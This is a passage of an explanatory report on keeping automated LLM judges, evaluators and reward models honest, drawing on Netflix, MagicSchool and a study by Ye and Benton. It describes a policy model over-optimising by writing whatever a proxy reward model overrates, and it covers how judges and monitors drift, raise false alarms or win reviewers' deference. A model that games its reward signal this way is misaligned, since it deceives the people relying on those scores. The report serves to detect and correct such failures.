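This allows for hard weeks, when the raters also disagree more, but it can be lenient. If three raters caught 95%, 90% and 80% of the bad explanations, the mean would be 88% and the standard deviation almost 8 points, so a judge that caught only 74% would raise no alert.

An alert starts an automatic revision of the judge's rubric, but a person has to approve the new version before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old one as a backup. In a five-week test with tens of millions of members, the judge never triggered an alert. That is a good sign for the judge, but it also means the repair process has never run in live use.

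Human reviewers found problems that the agreement scores didn't show. Some pairs of stand-up specials shared the same descriptive tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Some explanations met every criterion but were still confusing. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese account of Netflix's blog post of 14 October, adds that others passed a criterion only because of one empty adjective, such as "exciting". When a pattern recurred, Netflix's writing experts changed the guidelines that both the raters and the AI judge follow.

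MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had the opposite problem of too many alerts. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe 21 evaluators, each a judge model that looks for one kind of failure, such as flattery or a factual error. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures that the evaluators had reported over six months and confirmed only 6% of them. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The products hadn't changed, but the team had to investigate to be sure.

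The team chose a judge model for each evaluator, rewrote the rubrics so that borderline cases pass, and ran many of the evaluators up to five times on the same output, flagging the output only if every run reported a failure. The team tested these changes on 2,482 artificial test cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision per flag | 0.6% | 48.9% |

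An analyst would previously have had to read about 167 flags to find one real failure, but would now have to read about two. The comparison is inexact because the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier flags but checked all the later ones by hand. The team also tuned the evaluators on the same test cases, so precision on new cases may be lower.

To check that the evaluators hadn't just become lenient, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, and the revised evaluators caught all of them. This result is little evidence that they catch moderate failures, which the rule that all five runs must agree could easily miss. If each run catches a moderate failure 80% of the time and the runs are independent, all five will catch it only 33% of the time. MagicSchool separately records cases where the runs disagree and gives them lower priority.

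That trade-off suits a team looking for faults serious enough to justify changing a product. In a feedback parser, the same rule would keep blunt complaints and lose hedged ones, for which repeated runs are most likely to differ. Netflix's practice of discarding whatever the judge rejects has the same drawback. Netflix loses only an opportunity when an explanation is missing, but a policy trained without comments from one group of users learns to ignore those users. Netflix's weekly sample and MagicSchool's severe examples would work better for a parser. Developers could use comments with known meanings as the severe examples, including sarcasm, polite complaints and complaints about correct refusals, and run them after every change of model or prompt.

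### Fresh expert feedback during training

A weekly sample shows whether a judge still agrees with people. During training, the policy can cause disagreement by learning to write whatever the reward model overrates. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, May 2026), the policy trains on scores from a cheap reward model, called the proxy, while an expert periodically scores a small sample. If the proxy's scores keep rising but the expert's fall, the policy is over-optimising, and training stops. The expert then writes comments on fresh outputs, and the researchers use them to update the proxy before training resumes.

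Ye and Benton tried this on two tasks where no program can check the answer. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for research on AI alignment. Each model's proxy was built from that same model. In one version, the researchers put the expert's guidance in the proxy's prompt. They had the expert score about 100 outputs every 50 training steps and updated the proxy if the average fell by more than one standard deviation. In the other version, they retrained the proxy on the expert's full written assessments at fixed intervals. The table shows how much of the improvement from training directly on expert scores each method achieved.

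| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy without expert updates | 8% | 39% |
| Expert guidance in the prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retraining on expert assessments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Retraining the proxy worked well on both tasks. Adding guidance to the prompt helped with stories, but on research plans it did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. The policy over-optimised much sooner when the proxy was trained only on the expert's scores than when it was also trained on the written comments.

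One result weakens the case for sending doubtful cases to people. In the prompt-based version, Ye and Benton compared teaching the proxy with random outputs, with those on which its repeated scores varied most, and with those on which it and the expert disagreed most. None of these choices produced a better proxy than the others. Doubtful cases may still be the best place to find individual errors.

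The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger language model, Claude Opus, which could produce thousands of detailed assessments much more easily than people could. The prompt-based method used about 3,000 assessments for the stories, and one-twentieth of the number needed for direct training would be about 7,500. Reading 7,500 stories at ten minutes each would take experts 1,250 hours. Human experts would also disagree with one another and change their standards over time. And because the expert's scores define success, the method can't reveal a blind spot that the expert shares with the proxy.

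Developers could run a much smaller version of this check on the nurse's feedback by pausing training at intervals, having nurses comment on 100 new answers, and comparing the nurses' verdicts with the reward model's. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so frequent small checks are more useful than one large check at the end.

### When reviewers trust the machine's score

All the checks described so far depend on people being willing to disagree with the automated score. Research on pilots and doctors has found that people who supervise automated systems sometimes accept errors they would have noticed on their own, a tendency called automation bias. A reviewer who sees a comment already labeled "neutral", with a plausible reason, may read it as neutral too.

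If reviewers defer to the parser, they would distort the statistical corrections that depend on their labels. In the earlier example of users who hedge, the parser labelled 18% of comments as complaints when the true figure was 20%, because it missed complaints in 6% of comments and raised false alarms in 4%. Suppose reviewers can see the parser's labels and accept half of its errors. They will find missed complaints in only 3% of comments and false alarms in 2%, so the corrected figure will be 19% instead of 20%. The parser will also appear to be wrong on 5% of comments instead of 10%.

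Neither production case measured this. Kong and colleagues describe Netflix's protocol for training raters as internal, and don't say whether raters can see the judge's verdict. At MagicSchool, the immediate danger was that analysts would waste their attention on false alarms. Rohlfs and colleagues cite research on product warnings in which frequent warnings could make people more vigilant, so analysts would not necessarily start ignoring flags altogether.

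APEL offers indirect evidence that the way a system presents a choice can limit how much people defer to it. It listed the possible results in random order, so the students couldn't tell which one the language model had ranked first. The final answers were right 16 percentage points more often than the model's top-ranked answers, so the students can't have simply approved the model's choices. However, the trial had no group that could see the ranking, so it doesn't show how much hiding it helped.

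Developers could measure how much reviewers defer to the parser's labels. They could take 200 comments whose writers have confirmed what they meant, attach wrong labels to 50 of them, and show the labels to only half the reviewers. If reviewers who can't see the labels interpret 45 of those 50 comments correctly and those who can see them interpret only 30 correctly, the wrong labels led reviewers to misinterpret 15 more comments. The simplest precaution is to have reviewers record their own interpretation before they see the parser's. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but an approval is weak evidence that a label is right if reviewers also approve wrong ones.

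### Records that lead back to the comment

When a reviewer finds a bad label, the developers need to know where it came from and what else it affected. They can find out only if the system saved that information when it made the label.

| What to save | What developers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The comment word for word, with the answer and the conversation before it | Interpret the comment again with everything the parser had |
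| A code for the person who wrote it, and the language | Compare error rates between raters and groups |
| The versions of the parser, prompt and rubric | Distinguish a change in users from a change in the parser |
| The readings the parser considered, with their probabilities and its reason | Find comments it nearly interpreted differently |
| Each later change to the label and the rule behind it | Undo one faulty rule without repeating the rest |
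| Each human check, and whether the reviewer saw the label first | Estimate deference |
| The datasets, reward models and policies that used the label | Decide what to retrain |

In WildReward, Peng and colleagues describe each entry in their dataset as a conversation history, a request, an answer and a label. A reviewer with only these four things can judge the answer but can't check the label against the follow-up message it is supposed to represent. The reviewer also can't tell whether a positive label came from a user's praise, the mining step or gpt-oss-120b's opinion of the answer. The classifier is already prompted to give a brief reason with every label, so saving these reasons would require no extra model calls.

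A record of versions would have shortened MagicSchool's investigation. If the pass rate falls from 97% to 11% on the day the judge model changes, the first check is to run the old and new judges on the same outputs. A company that relies on an outside supplier may not have access to the old model, in which case saved outputs and verdicts from it are the next best option.

These records also contain private conversations, sometimes about a child's illness, and a code that links all of one person's comments. Developers could keep the codes separate from the text, restrict access and delete the comments after a fixed period, but someone might later need to check a deleted comment.

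Even with complete records, developers can't trace every reward to one comment. They can identify the source of a labelling function or a token reward, but a reward model's score for a new answer depends on all of its training data. To find out what a group of comments contributed, developers have to retrain the reward model with those comments removed or relabelled and compare the scores, much as Peng and colleagues did when they tested the refusal check. Developers can do this only if the records show which comments belong to the group.
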